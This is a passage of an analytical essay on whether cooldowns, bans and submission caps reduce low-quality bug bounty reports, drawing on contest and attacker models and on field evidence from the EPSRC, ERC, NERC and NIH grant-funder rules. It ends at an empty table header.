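The starting validity rate is plausible. TechSpot's *AI is flooding Apple with fake bug reports* (2026) puts curl's rate above 15% before the surge of AI reports and below 5% by 2025. Most reports to Google also lead to no product bug, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025).

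The one-round bar halves the number of reports but also loses 31% of the valid ones. Weak submitters' valid and invalid reports both fall by about 49%, because the bar's only effect on these people is to keep them out about half the time. Skilled submitters' invalid reports fall by about 89% and their valid ones by about 22%.

This is better than deleting every second report unread, which would lose half of the valid ones. If each report takes an hour to review, the programme saves nearly 20 hours for each valid report it loses. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how dangerous the flaws in the lost reports are.

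In this example, deterrence loses more valid reports for each invalid report it removes than a lockout does. One in five of the reports Ana holds back out of caution is valid, so her caution removes four invalid reports for every valid one. Locking Ben out removes about 32 invalid reports for every valid one. Deterrence works only on Ana here, and her doubtful reports are far more likely to be valid than Ben's. It therefore doesn't discourage the weakest reports first, contrary to the usual argument for it.

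A five-round bar raises Ana's break-even chance to about 63%, and a permanent ban after one rejection would raise it to about 85%. So longer bars make her choosier when there is no fixed budget. But with the five-round bar, the programme loses half of its valid reports, including more than a third of those from skilled people.

The result depends on how likely the doubtful reports are to be valid. If Ana's were 40% likely to be valid instead of 20%, she would keep sending them despite the one-round bar and would sit out about a quarter of her rounds. The programme would then lose about a quarter of its skilled submitters' valid reports only because those submitters were barred.

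### When a lighter load improves review

Azrieli assumes that the accuracy of review is fixed, but reviewers might well be more accurate with a lighter load. According to the kernel's documentation, maintainers sometimes have to ignore AI-assisted reports because so many are poor, and any real flaw described in an ignored report goes unfixed.

The example can include this if each percentage is the chance that a reported flaw is real, and overloaded reviewers confirm only 70% of the real flaws they receive. They never accept a false report, but a researcher whose real flaw is rejected must still sit out. Without a cooldown, reviewers confirm 5.7 flaws a round.

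| Real flaws that reviewers confirm after the bar | Flaws confirmed per round | Change from no bar |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, as before | 3.6 | −37% |
| 90% | 4.9 | −14% |
| 100% | 5.7 | −1% |

Better review can therefore recover most of the loss, but in this example even perfect review only returns the programme to roughly where it started. Better review also makes the bar fairer. Reviewers who are 70% accurate reject 37% of Ana's strong reports, compared with 10% for reviewers who make no mistakes.

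Better review would matter more if overloaded reviewers were also accepting false reports. Suppose that some of Ben's 3% chance of acceptance comes from such mistakes. If they account for more than about 35% of his successes, removing them would push his chance below the 2% at which a report breaks even, and he would stop sending reports. Better review would then deter the people whom a cooldown can't deter. A programme could get the same effect without barring anyone if it improved its reviewing in another way, such as by hiring.

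### Flaws that keep

In Azrieli's model, an idea that isn't submitted in its round is lost. But a security flaw usually stays in the software until somebody fixes it, so a researcher on cooldown can write the report and submit it when the cooldown ends.

If Ana can store a report during the cooldown and send it along with her next one, the cooldown no longer deters her from sending doubtful reports. A report with a 90% chance of acceptance has an expected value of $898, and delaying it by one round costs her 3% of that, or about $27, compared with $415 for a missed round in the model. A doubtful report gains her $184 on average, while the 80% risk of a $27 delay costs her about $22.

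A researcher who waits to report a flaw risks somebody else reporting it first. *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow?* (2016) describes the resulting incentive to submit early, though researchers also gain from waiting if the programme raises its rewards over time. Ana would hold back her doubtful reports only if the chance of losing a flaw while she was barred reached roughly one in two.

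That chance used to be tiny. Lbath and colleagues cite an older estimate that other people rediscover about 5.7% of privately held flaws in a year, which works out at roughly one in 200 over thirty days. The chance now seems much higher for flaws found with AI. The kernel's documentation tells reporters to treat such flaws as public because several researchers tend to find them at once, often on the same day. *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* (Coopersmith, 2026) quotes another maintainer, Jeremy Stanley, who was tempted to assume that others could trivially discover any flaw found with a language model. Coopersmith adds that maintainers of the kernel and of several widely used internet name servers seem to agree.

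*HoF-Bench* (2026) suggests that this goes a little too far. In its tests, AI tools could rediscover most of the real flaws that an AI system had found earlier, but no single run found most of them. Repeated scans found more, and scans with different models found more still. The tools were also given the right files to search, which made the task easier. The risk of losing a flaw to another reporter therefore depends on how many other people are scanning the same code, and it is probably low for a flaw that took a person weeks of unusual work to find.

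Waiting also puts the software's users at risk, because an attacker may find the flaw while the researcher is barred. Rudra (2026) explains in *Ignore Linux Kernel Maintainers for 7 Days, Face Consequences* that the kernel team doesn't keep AI-found bugs secret until a fix is ready, partly because others are probably already working on an exploit. A barred researcher may also have other buyers. TechSpot reports a black-market value of up to $200,000 for one of the exploits that Bynario, the Milan startup, couldn't at first report to Apple.

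Barred researchers also have legal alternatives. By the time of the 2022 study of duplicates, HackerOne alone hosted programmes for more than 1,400 organisations. The study also found that researchers move quickly to new programmes with higher pay and easier bugs. If Ana can spend her missed round on a similar programme that pays $800 per flaw, the bar costs her only about a fifth of what it otherwise would, which is too little to stop her sending her doubtful reports. A bar across the whole platform would be much harder to ignore than a bar from one programme. No bar affects somebody who has found a single flaw and never expects to find another.

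### Many reports before the first verdict

Azrieli's model allows each participant one entry per round, an assumption that may not hold in a bug bounty. Bynario found more than 50 potential flaws in three weeks, and a first verdict on HackerOne can take four business days. A team finding flaws at Bynario's rate could submit about ten reports before getting a verdict on the first.

A cooldown triggered by any rejection disadvantages people who send many reports at once. If Ana sends ten reports and each is 90% likely to be valid, the chance of at least one rejection is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65%, compared with 10% for someone who sends a single report of the same quality. A rule based on the share of reports rejected would treat the two more evenly.

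How often a researcher has to sit out also depends on whether duplicates count as rejections. Suppose 35% of Ana's valid reports are duplicates, a figure in the middle of the range from the 2022 study. If she sends only her strong reports, one at a time, she sits out about 5% of rounds when duplicates don't count and about 17% when they do, even though her work is equally good in both cases.

Ben can get around the bar by saving up reports. If he sits out every other round and sends two reports each time he returns, the reviewers receive as many from him as before. Waiting is less risky for him than for Ana, because nobody else will report a nonexistent flaw before he does. To incapacitate him, a programme needs to limit how many reports he can send at once as well as how soon he can return.

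The kernel's new rules come close to this for newcomers. A person's first report must go out on its own, and the sender must hold any others until someone confirms that the first is in good shape, according to Rudra. Immunefi, a bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, limits new accounts to one report every 24 hours until they earn a first payment, Oyama and colleagues report. Both rules make the contest more like the one in Azrieli's model, though neither is a cooldown.

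HackerOne's new order of review could have the opposite effect. Sprague says that HackerOne now gives priority to researchers with a strong Signal, and that reports from others wait longer. This spares good researchers the longer wait. But if a cooldown starts only with the verdict, a slower verdict also gives a weak submitter more time to send reports before the cooldown begins. Prioritising by Signal also departs from another of Azrieli's assumptions, that reviewers don't know who sent an entry.

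### New accounts

The example also assumes that a barred person stays away. Missing a round costs Ben about $5.30, so he gains by opening a new account if the expense and trouble come to less than that. If Ana opened a new account, she would lose her reputation and, with it, her place near the front of the queue.

If all ninety weak submitters evade the one-round bar and all ten skilled ones obey it, the programme receives about 95 reports a round instead of 100. Valid reports fall from 8.2 to 7.0 a round, and the validity rate falls from 8.2% to 7.4%. The cooldown then makes the queue slightly worse, because it affects only the skilled submitters, whose reports the programme most wants. Where a real programme falls between this result and the earlier one depends largely on how well it checks identities.

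## Theory: when fewer submitters leave the software maker worse off

Azrieli's contest leaves out effort, but a bug bounty researcher can spend an hour checking whether a suspected flaw is real before reporting it. *Banishing Misaligned Incentives for Validating Reports in Bug-Bounty Platforms* (Laszka, Zhao and Grossklags, 2016) models that choice and compares rules that might encourage checking. Other models add attackers, who look for the same flaws but never submit reports, so the platform's rules don't deter them. In these models, a rule that discourages researchers can cost the software maker more in breaches than it saves in triage.

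### Checking before sending

In the model by Laszka and colleagues, researchers divide their time between looking for possible flaws and checking the ones they have found. Only some of these flaws are real (20% in the numerical example), and checking one shows for certain whether it is. Researchers report all their finds except those they have checked and ruled out.

Without a rule against invalid reports, submitters don't check their reports before sending them. A valid report earns the same bounty whether or not its sender checked it, and an invalid one carries no penalty, so checking would waste their time.

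An accuracy threshold admits only researchers whose reports are valid often enough, much like HackerOne's Signal requirements. If a share φ of finds are real and the programme demands an accuracy of α, a researcher has to check this share of them:

(α − φ)/(α(1 − φ))

When φ is 20%, a researcher must check 75% of finds to reach an accuracy of 50%. Out of 100 finds, 20 are real. Checking 75 leaves 25 unchecked, of which 20 are false, so the researcher sends 20 valid reports and 20 invalid ones. To reach an accuracy of 74%, the researcher must check 91% of finds.

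The second rule limits how many reports each person may send in a given period. The third, which Laszka and colleagues proposed, raises bounties but deducts a charge for each invalid report.

In the example, a valid report is worth 10 to the programme, processing any report costs 1, and the best bounty without a rule is 2.07. The table shows how much each rule can add to the programme's net benefit.

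| Rule | Everyone is good at checking | Half are good at it, half are bad |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy threshold | 70% | 31% |
| Rate limit | 55% | 13% |
| Charge per invalid report | 69% | 52% |

The first column of results shows a fixed bounty of 2.07, and the second shows the best bounty for each rule. The rate limit is the least reliable of the three rules, because setting it slightly too strict or too loose loses most of the benefit. The charge does best in a mixed group because it lets submitters decide how much to check. Solving the model again shows that, at the best setting, good checkers check everything, while bad checkers check nothing and pay the charge.

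These rules can also reduce the number of valid reports. With the bounty fixed at 2.07, a charge high enough to make good checkers check everything cuts valid reports by about 29%, because checking takes time and makes each find less profitable. A higher bounty can make up for this. In the mixed group, the best combination uses a bounty of about 3.5 and yields about 5% more valid reports than the programme received without a rule. Laszka and colleagues warn that if the bounty is too low, none of the rules helps and researchers may stop looking for flaws.

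According to Zhou and Hui (2026) in *Crowdsourcing from Hackers*, Zhao, Laszka and Grossklags (2017) also examined how to reduce invalid reports and how to allocate researchers.

### A penalty that nobody collects

A cooldown, which Laszka and colleagues didn't model, resembles their charge because both penalise the sender for each rejection. However, a cooldown takes the sender's time and brings the programme no money. If senders pay the charge but nobody receives it, the best gain in the mixed group falls from 52% to about 33%, roughly the same as for an accuracy threshold.

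A cooldown also penalises people by different amounts. In the earlier example, an accepted report pays $1,000, a rejected one costs $20, and a one-round bar costs Ana $415 and Ben about $5. Suppose they can pay to find out whether a report is valid. Without the bar, Ana would spend up to $16 to check one of her doubtful reports, which have a 20% chance of being valid. With the bar, she would spend up to $200, because sending such a report unchecked is no longer worth the risk. The bar raises Ben's limit only from about $19 to $25.

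This improves the case for deterrence. The earlier calculation assumed that Ana would hold back all her doubtful reports, including the one in five that are valid. If a check costs less than $200, she can find and send the valid ones, and the programme loses only the invalid ones.

A deposit would do more to discourage Ben. If the programme kept $25 for each invalid report, as Code4rena does, Ben would lose an average of about $14 per report and stop sending them. Ana would still send all her reports. The programme would receive 10 reports a round, 5.5 of them valid, compared with 50.4 reports and 5.7 valid ones under the one-round bar. But if Ben is overconfident, he will pay the deposit and keep sending reports, whereas a cooldown would shut him out for a while.

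### The race with attackers

So far, a programme that loses a report has lost only that report's value. In *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024) model the case where an attacker might find the flaw instead. The maker first chooses when to release its software and how much to pay for flaws. Expert researchers and attackers then decide how hard to search for severe flaws, and only the first to find one gains from it. The maker pays a bounty if a researcher is first, but suffers a breach, which costs far more, if an attacker is.

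A higher bounty makes researchers search harder, so they win more of these races. The best bounty is therefore higher when a breach would do more damage or attackers have more to gain. It is lower when researchers also value recognition. Gal-Or and colleagues show that whenever a programme is feasible, it increases the maker's expected profit.

More researchers aren't always better, even in this model. The best number of experts to invite to a private programme is smaller than the expected number of attackers. The model also leaves out the cost of triage, although Gal-Or and colleagues acknowledge that extra reports can clog a queue without reducing the risk of a breach by much.

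Oyama and colleagues added that cost and a second one, called friction, which researchers bear when they take part. Friction stands for rules such as deposits, caps on submissions and demands for a working proof of concept. Researchers join until the expected payoff of the last one to join just equals the friction. When a platform makes its rules stricter, some researchers leave, and those who remain face fewer rivals. Attackers don't use the platform, so their number stays the same.

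In their main example, ten attackers compete with the researchers, a breach costs the maker 30 and the bounty for a severe flaw is 20.46, all in arbitrary units. The friction rises from 0.1285 to 0.1750. Oyama and colleagues chose these values to produce a large change in the number of experts, so the example doesn't predict how many would leave a real platform. Solving their equations again gives the amounts behind the change in cost:

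| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Expert researchers | 25.8 | 8.8 |
| Their total search effort | 9.25 | 3.68 |
| Severe flaws that attackers find first | 58% | 81% |
| Expected cost of breaches | 8.6 | 12.2 |
| Expected spending on severe bounties | 4.5 | 2.1 |
| Breaches and severe bounties together | 13.1 | 14.3 |

Each remaining expert searches about 17% harder, but this doesn't make up for the two-thirds who left. The maker spends less on bounties but loses more to breaches, so overall it is worse off by about 1.18 before counting triage.

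The total triage cost is the total search effort multiplied by what Oyama and colleagues call the triage burden, which combines the cost of handling a report with the number of reports per unit of effort. The stricter rules reduce effort by 5.57, so they save 5.57 times the burden. They start to pay off when that saving reaches 1.18, at a burden of about 0.211.

The burden doesn't convert directly into dollars, but at the threshold, triage before the rule change costs the maker about 1.95, or 44% of what it spends on severe bounties. If triage costs less than that, the stricter rules leave the maker in this example worse off.

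The threshold rises with the cost of a breach, from 0.118 when a breach costs 10 to 0.849 when it costs 100. A company with more to lose from a breach therefore needs a larger triage problem to justify driving researchers away. Part of the rise between breach costs of 30 and 100 occurs because, at 100, the higher friction drives out every expert. It then pays off only when triage is so expensive that having no programme would be cheaper.

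Oyama and colleagues found a positive threshold in all fourteen sets of values they tried, but its size depends heavily on the attackers. In the main example, attackers are the first to find most of the severe flaws, whereas in practice they exploit only a few per cent of disclosed flaws. When Oyama and colleagues lowered the attackers' gains so that attackers found between 5% and 50% of flaws first, the threshold fell to between 0.03 and 0.20. With a burden of 0.2, the stricter rules would then help the maker, whereas they hurt it slightly in the main example.

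### A maker that changes its bounty

These thresholds assume that the maker sets its bounty without considering triage and does not change it when the platform changes its rules. In the main example, a maker that keeps adjusting its bounty never gains from the extra friction. If it wants fewer researchers, it can lower the bounty, which also saves money on each one it pays. Friction also reduces the number of researchers, but makes it more expensive to keep any given number of them.

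With a triage burden of 0.20, for instance, such a maker starts with a bounty of 17.34 and 15 experts. After the friction rises, its best response is to raise the bounty to 19.67, which keeps 6.3 experts when all would otherwise leave. The maker's total cost still rises from 14.56 to 14.99. The loss from friction shrinks as the triage burden grows, but reaches zero only at a burden of 0.302, above which the best bounty attracts nobody.

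There is an exception when participating takes so little effort that researchers would join even with no bounty. The maker then can't reduce their number by paying less, and making it harder to participate can help.

That exception may matter more now that AI has made reports so easy to produce. Oyama and colleagues point out that the recent surge in reports followed the arrival of AI tools, without any change in bounties. The firms that Bugcrowd caught collecting verdicts as training data would presumably continue if the bounty fell. A lower bounty could therefore drive away skilled researchers without stopping many of the junk reports.

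Raising bounties to bring researchers back may not work well either. Oyama and colleagues cite an older estimate that pay has little effect on the supply of reports, but *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* found that higher rewards attracted significantly more work from both veterans and newcomers.

A platform that looks only at statistics on active researchers could easily mistake the loss of researchers for an improvement. In the main example with a fixed bounty, each expert's chance of being first to find a given severe flaw rises from 1.69% to 2.30%, because there are fewer rivals and everyone searches harder. Average earnings per active researcher also rise. But the share of severe flaws that researchers find first falls from about 44% to 20%.

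### What a maker can learn from its records

Oyama and colleagues propose a test for whether a rule has helped. It has if:

savings > cost of a breach × drop in valid severe reports

The savings are the money the software maker no longer spends on triage and bounties. The test assumes the worst case, in which attackers find and exploit every flaw that researchers no longer report. A rule that passes the test has therefore helped, though one that fails may also have helped.

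The earlier example of the one-round bar shows how demanding this is. The bar cut reports from 100 to 50.4 a round and valid ones from 8.2 to 5.7. If triage costs $100 a report, the programme saves $4,960 on triage and $2,500 on bounties, or about $3,000 for each of the 2.5 valid reports lost. If all of those reports described severe flaws, the bar would pass the test only if a breach cost less than $3,000, which is unrealistic for a severe flaw. At $1 million a breach, the bar would still save money on average if attackers exploited fewer than about three in a thousand of the unreported flaws. Whether the bar passes therefore depends almost entirely on the probability of exploitation, which the programme's records don't contain.

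Most software makers also can't find out whether a rule has left them worse off by waiting to see whether breaches increase. In the main example, reports fall by a factor of about 2.5 and breaches rise by a factor of about 1.4. Oyama and colleagues calculate that a maker needs at least 13 events to have a good chance of detecting the fall in reports and at least 112 to have a good chance of detecting the rise in breaches. Few companies will ever record 112 breaches, so most could detect only the fall in reports.

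Smaller changes in the number of reports are also hard to detect. By the same method, detecting the fall from 8.2 to 5.7 valid reports a round requires about 100 events. That could take years in a programme that receives a few valid reports a month.

### Friction that falls on everyone

The model includes no low-quality reports, although platforms introduced these rules to stop them. Oyama and colleagues acknowledge this serious gap. Every report costs the same to process, and fewer reports always means less searching by experts who might have found something. The model therefore measures the loss from discouraging good researchers but not the main benefit of a rule, which is getting rid of people who find nothing.

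It also applies the same friction to every expert, whereas the cost of a cooldown depends on how often a person is rejected. In the earlier example, the one-round bar reduces Ben's expected income by almost half and Ana's by about 21%. Most of Ana's loss comes from holding back doubtful reports. If she can check those for $50 each, her loss falls to about 8%. The reduction is still larger for her in dollars, so it could persuade her to move to a programme without a cooldown. But it is a much smaller share of her income, so fewer experts should leave than if the bar halved everyone's income.

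This advantage depends on accurate review. Oyama and colleagues note that wrongful rejections act like a random cost of taking part. If overloaded reviewers confirm only 70% of real flaws, the one-round bar cuts Ana's income by about 29%, even though her work is as good as before. A filter that stopped only worthless reports would save the same triage costs without discouraging good researchers, but it is hard to build.

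A cooldown also differs from friction because it is temporary. In Oyama and colleagues' model, experts who leave stop searching for the maker's flaws altogether, while a barred researcher can still report a flaw once the bar ends. The risk that an attacker finds the flaw during the delay used to be small. Oyama and colleagues cite data from the research organisation RAND in which fewer than 1% of flaws were found by someone else within ninety days, compared with about 40% over fourteen years. Researchers and attackers also tend to find different kinds of flaws. The RAND data, however, predate the AI tools that have made rediscovery more common.

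The remaining danger is that a barred submitter becomes an attacker. Oyama and colleagues treat submitters and attackers as separate groups, but Zhou and Hui's model includes people who would exploit a flaw if nobody offered them a better price for it. A bounty makes the software safer partly by paying these people to report flaws instead. A cooldown temporarily removes that offer, and someone whose sound report has just been rejected may exploit a flaw rather than wait for the cooldown to end.

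Zhou and Hui also show why a maker might accept this risk. In their model, adding researchers who would never attack always makes the software more secure, but it can reduce the maker's payoff because the maker pays more bounties. In that case, the maker could profit from a rule that keeps some of these researchers out, even though its users would be less safe.

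## Field evidence from research funders that bar unsuccessful applicants

The models don't show how many people a real cooldown would deter, or which people. The closest field evidence comes from public research funders, some of which have restricted unsuccessful applicants for years. Britain's Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC) and the European Research Council (ERC), the European Union's funder of basic research, both did so to protect overworked reviewers. Both also changed other rules at about the same time, so the effect of the restrictions is hard to isolate.

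### Britain's limit on repeatedly unsuccessful applicants

In March 2009, EPSRC announced that it planned to bar repeatedly unsuccessful applicants from applying for 12 months. The rule covered anyone who had, within two years, sent at least three proposals that failed before reaching a panel or ranked in the bottom half of a panel's list, and who had also won funding for less than 25% of their proposals. The University of Lincoln's *Research Council Toughens Up Resubmission Policy* (2009) quotes EPSRC's forecast that the rule would affect 200 to 250 people, who made up 5% of applicants and sent 10% of applications.

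More than 1,900 people signed a petition against the plan, according to Physics World's *UK research council backtracks on funding ban*. They were especially angry that EPSRC meant to count failures from before the rule existed. EPSRC agreed not to apply the rule retrospectively, delayed it until 2010, and replaced the ban with a limit of one application in 12 months. A restricted researcher could still submit their best idea, so the final rule was closer to a quota for people with poor records than to a full cooldown. EPSRC also warned people who were one failure away from the limit, according to its *Unsuccessful applicants and resubmissions*.

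Corbyn (2009), in *Chemists up in arms over EPSRC's exclusion policy*, reported a letter from more than 100 chemists who feared that the original rule could blacklist "almost all" chemistry researchers. That was far too pessimistic, but bad luck could have put frequent applicants over the threshold. If panels had ranked proposals at random and funded the top 26%, EPSRC's success rate at the time, someone who sent three proposals in two years would have had a 12.5% chance of meeting both conditions for exclusion, and someone who sent six a 43% chance. Real panels do better than chance, so these figures are only a rough upper limit for a researcher of average ability.

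The table combines EPSRC's figures with those in *Wish granted* (Jump, 2010), *Research council bucks trend on funding success* (Jump, 2011) and *Research grant success rates, 2013* (Times Higher Education). The application totals for the last two years are estimates based on reported percentage changes.

| Year (April to March) | Applications | Success rate | People under the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
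| 2008–09 | 5,052 | 26% | None |
| 2009–10 | 3,263 | 30% | None |
| 2010–11 | 2,568 | 36% | 115 at the start |
| 2011–12 | About 1,930 | 42% | 36 on average |
| 2012–13 | About 2,930 | 34% | 16 |

### How much of the fall came from the limit

EPSRC credits the policy with the 35% fall in applications between 2008–09 and 2009–10. But the limit took effect on 1 April 2010, the day after 2009–10 ended, so it can't have barred anyone during that period. It may have deterred some people in advance. The 115 researchers whom EPSRC restricted at the start presumably made some of their unsuccessful applications in 2009–10, so applicants that year had a reason to be careful.

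Another rule from the same announcement probably reduced applications more than the ban did. Researchers had been able to revise a rejected proposal and resubmit it after six months, but EPSRC stopped accepting uninvited resubmissions. Applications fell by 1,789, while the people EPSRC first planned to ban accounted for only about 500 a year by its own forecast.

Once in force, the limit also blocked too few applications to explain more than a small part of the decline. EPSRC's forecast implies that the people it expected to restrict each sent a little over two applications a year. Limiting 115 such people to one each would have removed about 140 applications in 2010–11, when the total fell by roughly 700. The following year, the limit covered 36 people on average and applications fell by another quarter, as Times Higher Education reported.

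It is unclear how much of the rest was deterrence. Ian Walmsley of the University of Oxford told Jump that applications had fallen across the British research councils, which suggests a common cause. But Jump also reported that success rates were falling at other councils while EPSRC's rose. EPSRC had also begun to favour particular research areas, which may have discouraged applicants. Chemistry World's *Approval rates rise to their highest level in a decade* describes that policy as one of EPSRC's most controversial.

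Applications then rose by 52% in 2012–13, while the limit was still in place. The value of EPSRC's awards nearly doubled that year, and people may have returned because the success rate had been 42% the year before. Similarly, in Azrieli's model, entering becomes more attractive when there are fewer rivals. EPSRC received 3,259 applications in 2016–17, still about a third below the 2008–09 level. The resubmission ban could explain this lasting drop at least as well as fear of a limit that covered 16 people.

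EPSRC suspended the limit in May 2023 and later extended the suspension until further notice. The University of Cambridge (2023) told its researchers that anyone under the limit could again apply freely. Comparing applications before and after the suspension might have shown the limit's effect, but EPSRC was moving to a new application system at the same time.

*Science Utopia?* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives some idea of how much work resubmissions can create. It used AI agents to simulate researchers who submit papers, review them and compete for funding. Over ten simulated years, allowing authors to resubmit rejected papers raised submissions from 6,566 to 13,952. Reviews per active reviewer rose from about two to 6.64.

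This is weak evidence about people. The agents are language models that decide whether to resubmit after reading their reviews, their past record and the cost, and scientists may not choose the same way. The agents also pick existing papers from an archive instead of writing their own. Much of the increase follows from the simulation's settings. Conferences accept a fixed share of papers, and simulated authors got about 30% to 39% of theirs accepted, depending on how they chose topics. At 35%, an author who resubmitted every paper until it was accepted would need almost three submissions per paper. Because some authors give up, the figure is around two. The experiment also tested a rule about papers, so it doesn't show what happens when authors are barred from submitting something new.

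### Europe's bars after a low score

The ERC's bar depends on the score of a single proposal. Panels shortlist proposals, then interview the applicants. A proposal that doesn't make the shortlist gets a B, or a C if the panel thinks it weaker. Under the rules the ERC (2026) published for its 2027 competitions, an applicant who got a B in the previous year's competition for one of the ordinary single-researcher grants can't apply for any of them. A C bars the applicant for two years. Applicants who lose after an interview may apply again the next year. The bar therefore exempts the applicants who came closest to winning, much like the low-score version of exclusion that Azrieli considered.

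The ERC has lengthened and widened these bars as applications have grown. In its 2026 call for Synergy Grants, which fund groups of two to four lead researchers, it began barring anyone whose Synergy proposal had scored a B the year before. EU-Büro's *ERC Synergy Grant Call 2026* reports that the call still drew 957 applications, 34% more than the previous one. Applications had risen 30% the year before, without the new bar. They might have grown even faster in 2026 without it, but the bar was clearly too small to stop the growth.

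In April 2026 the ERC proposed to extend each bar by a year, so that a B would keep an applicant out for two years and a C for three. ERC president Maria Leptin explained in a letter to researchers that panels had worked well with 50 to 150 proposals each, but some now had more than 250. The ERC had added panel members and asked applicants to consider whether their ideas were ready, with limited effect.

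Thirteen days later, after protests, the ERC withdrew the longer bars for the single-researcher grants. It kept a wider bar for Synergy Grants, under which a low score in certain other competitions also makes a researcher ineligible. One ineligible member now disqualifies the whole group, so a bar on one researcher can stop three colleagues who have never had a low score. Previously, the others could continue without that person. The first call under these rules opens in February 2027, so there are no results yet.

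The ERC's usual bars on unsuccessful applicants were in force when its 2027 competition for Starting Grants, which fund early-career researchers, closed in October. It received 7,710 applications, 60% more than the year before, according to The Brussels Times' *EU research grant applications surge 60% amid €594m funding limit* (2026). Changes to other rules make the increase hard to interpret. The ERC had widened the range of career stages at which people could apply, which should raise the total. But it had also limited everyone to one proposal for the year and stopped past holders of a Starting Grant from applying for another, which should lower it.

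The surge also weakens the bar's deterrent effect. EU-Büro's *Results of the ERC Starting Grant Call 2026* reports a success rate of 8.8%, down from 12.2% in the previous call, and the ERC expects to fund about one in 20 applicants in 2027. At that rate, an average applicant who misses a call gives up a 5% chance of a grant, less than half the chance they would have given up two years earlier. When the budget is fixed, a bar therefore deters people least when reviewers have the most applications to read. A bounty programme without a fixed budget mostly avoids this problem.

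### Who stopped applying

The evidence on EPSRC's policy is mostly the impressions of university managers, who disagree. David Price, vice-provost for research at University College London, told Jump that the policy had deterred as many strong researchers as weak ones. He said people were afraid to submit good ideas in case they failed the first time. That fear has more to do with the ban on resubmitting an idea than with the limit on applicants. Price also told researchers that being "blacklisted" could be a badge of honour because it meant they had lots of ideas, but they still saw it as a mark against their careers. A pro vice-chancellor at another university, who spoke to Jump anonymously, thought the measures had reached the right people, those who kept applying in the hope of getting lucky.

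Physicist Philip Moriarty objected to the rule's assumption that a proposal's place in a panel's ranking directly reflects its quality. If it doesn't, some of the people restricted by the rule were good researchers who had been unlucky, though none of these accounts includes an estimate of how many.

Another British funder, the Natural Environment Research Council (NERC), has better figures, though for a different rule. From 2015 it capped the number of proposals from any university whose success rate was below 20%, leaving the university to choose whose proposals to submit. The figures from NERC (2021) separate researchers who qualified as new investigators from everyone else. The table compares the last three rounds before NERC announced the cap with three rounds from July 2016 to July 2017, after the cap had settled in.

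| | Before the cap | Under the cap |
|---|---|---|
| Applications from new investigators | 210 | 76 |
| Grants to new investigators | 18 | 15 |
| Applications from others | 738 | 462 |
| Grants to others | 91 | 91 |

Applications fell by 64% among new investigators and 37% among everyone else, so universities held back their newer staff much more. However, new investigators' success rate rose from under 9% to almost 20%, the same as everyone else's. If universities had held people back at random, new investigators should have remained less successful. Universities seem to have held back mainly proposals that would have failed, although new investigators' grants fell from 18 to 15, and these numbers are too small to rule out some harm.

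Two features limit what this shows about cooldowns. Universities chose which proposals to submit after reading them, whereas a cooldown leaves that choice to individuals. NERC also cut the maximum grant from £1.2 million to £800,000 to fund more grants, which may have changed who wanted to apply. The figures do support the suspicion about EPSRC that a funder can lose applications merely by announcing a rule. NERC's applications fell by a quarter, from 333 to 250, between the last round before the announcement and the next one, before the cap on applications took effect.

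The ERC's bars show little sign of having driven women away. Women submitted nearly 43% of Starting Grant proposals in the 2026 competition, the highest share since 2007, according to the ERC's *Starting Grants 2026 applications* (2025). They submitted 25% of proposals in the competition for established researchers, a share the ERC describes as similar to the previous call. These shares would hide an effect if other changes were bringing more women in, and they don't show whether women with low scores return as often as men do once a bar ends.

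Funders should most want applicants who narrowly missed funding to apply again. Jin and colleagues found that researchers simulated with language models who narrowly won early funding had no significant career advantage over the next three years compared with those who narrowly missed it. This would be reassuring if it held for real scientists, but they may give up after a rejection for reasons that don't apply to a language model, such as a contract that is about to end.

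### A yearly cap for AI-written proposals

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the country's main funder of medical research, faced a problem closer to that of bug bounties. It reported evidence that AI tools had enabled lead researchers to submit more than 40 different applications in a single round (NIH, 2025). A cooldown could not have stopped such a batch, because every application would have arrived before the first rejection.

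NIH instead limited each lead researcher to six applications per calendar year, starting with those due on 25 September 2025. The limit covers new applications, renewals and revised versions of rejected proposals, regardless of whether the researcher's earlier applications were funded. A separate part of the policy excludes proposals substantially developed by AI, which NIH does not consider the applicant's original ideas.

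NIH's cap of six proposals a year cuts a batch of 40 by 85% without anyone having to judge it first. Rejected and funded proposals count equally towards the cap, so researchers aren't penalised for bad luck, but someone can still send six poor proposals every year. NIH expected the cap to affect relatively few people, since not many had been sending more than six a year. It would do much less if AI led thousands of researchers to send four proposals instead of two, because they would still be under the limit. The ERC guards against both patterns by combining a cap of one proposal a year with a bar after a low score.

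A limit of six reports a year would be severe in a bug bounty. At the rate Bynario was finding potential flaws in macOS, it would have reached that limit in about three days.

### Where bug bounties differ from grant competitions

A funder's success rate depends mostly on how many applicants compete for a fixed budget. EPSRC's rose from 26% to 42% in three years, but the number of grants fell from roughly 1,300 to 800, estimated by multiplying each year's success rate by its applications. A bounty's validity rate is more informative, because no budget limits how many reports can be valid.

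A fixed budget also reduces the loss when an excellent scientist stays away, because the money goes to the next proposal on the list, which may be almost as good. But when a researcher withholds a report of a severe flaw, nothing replaces it unless somebody else finds the same flaw.

Funders know who their applicants are. The ERC requires a binding letter of support from the institution that will host the project, so a barred scientist can't return under a new name. EPSRC informed universities when their staff came under its limit. Bournemouth University kept a central record of them, and urged anyone applying to EPSRC to have colleagues review the proposal first. EPSRC's limit also covered co-investigators, so a researcher couldn't get round it by asking a colleague to lead the project. An independent bug bounty researcher usually has no employer to check a report or confirm who sent it.

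Grant competitions are also slow enough for a bar to take effect before the next application. The ERC's 2027 Starting Grant call closed on 14 October 2026, and applicants will learn by May whether they passed the first step, well before another October deadline. They can't submit more proposals while they wait because each is limited to one, whereas a bounty participant can submit many reports before the first is judged.

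A scientist barred for a year may be able to use the time to improve a proposal, and Leptin's letter advised some applicants to postpone voluntarily for that reason. A finished report of a real flaw, however, gains very little from waiting.

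## The cooldown rules now in force on bug bounty platforms

In Azrieli's contest, one loss excludes a person from the next round. HackerOne, Bugcrowd and Apple allow several poor reports before they pause anyone. Their rules differ mainly in how many failures they allow and who can return early, which matters most for promising beginners.

The table compares HackerOne's pause, Bugcrowd's suspension and the weekly cap in Bugcrowd's *Submission Limit* with Apple's pause and the cap on open reports that Ticong described. Bugcrowd's managed bounties are the paid programmes it runs for customers.

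| Rule | Trigger | Length | Early release | Scope | Identity check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
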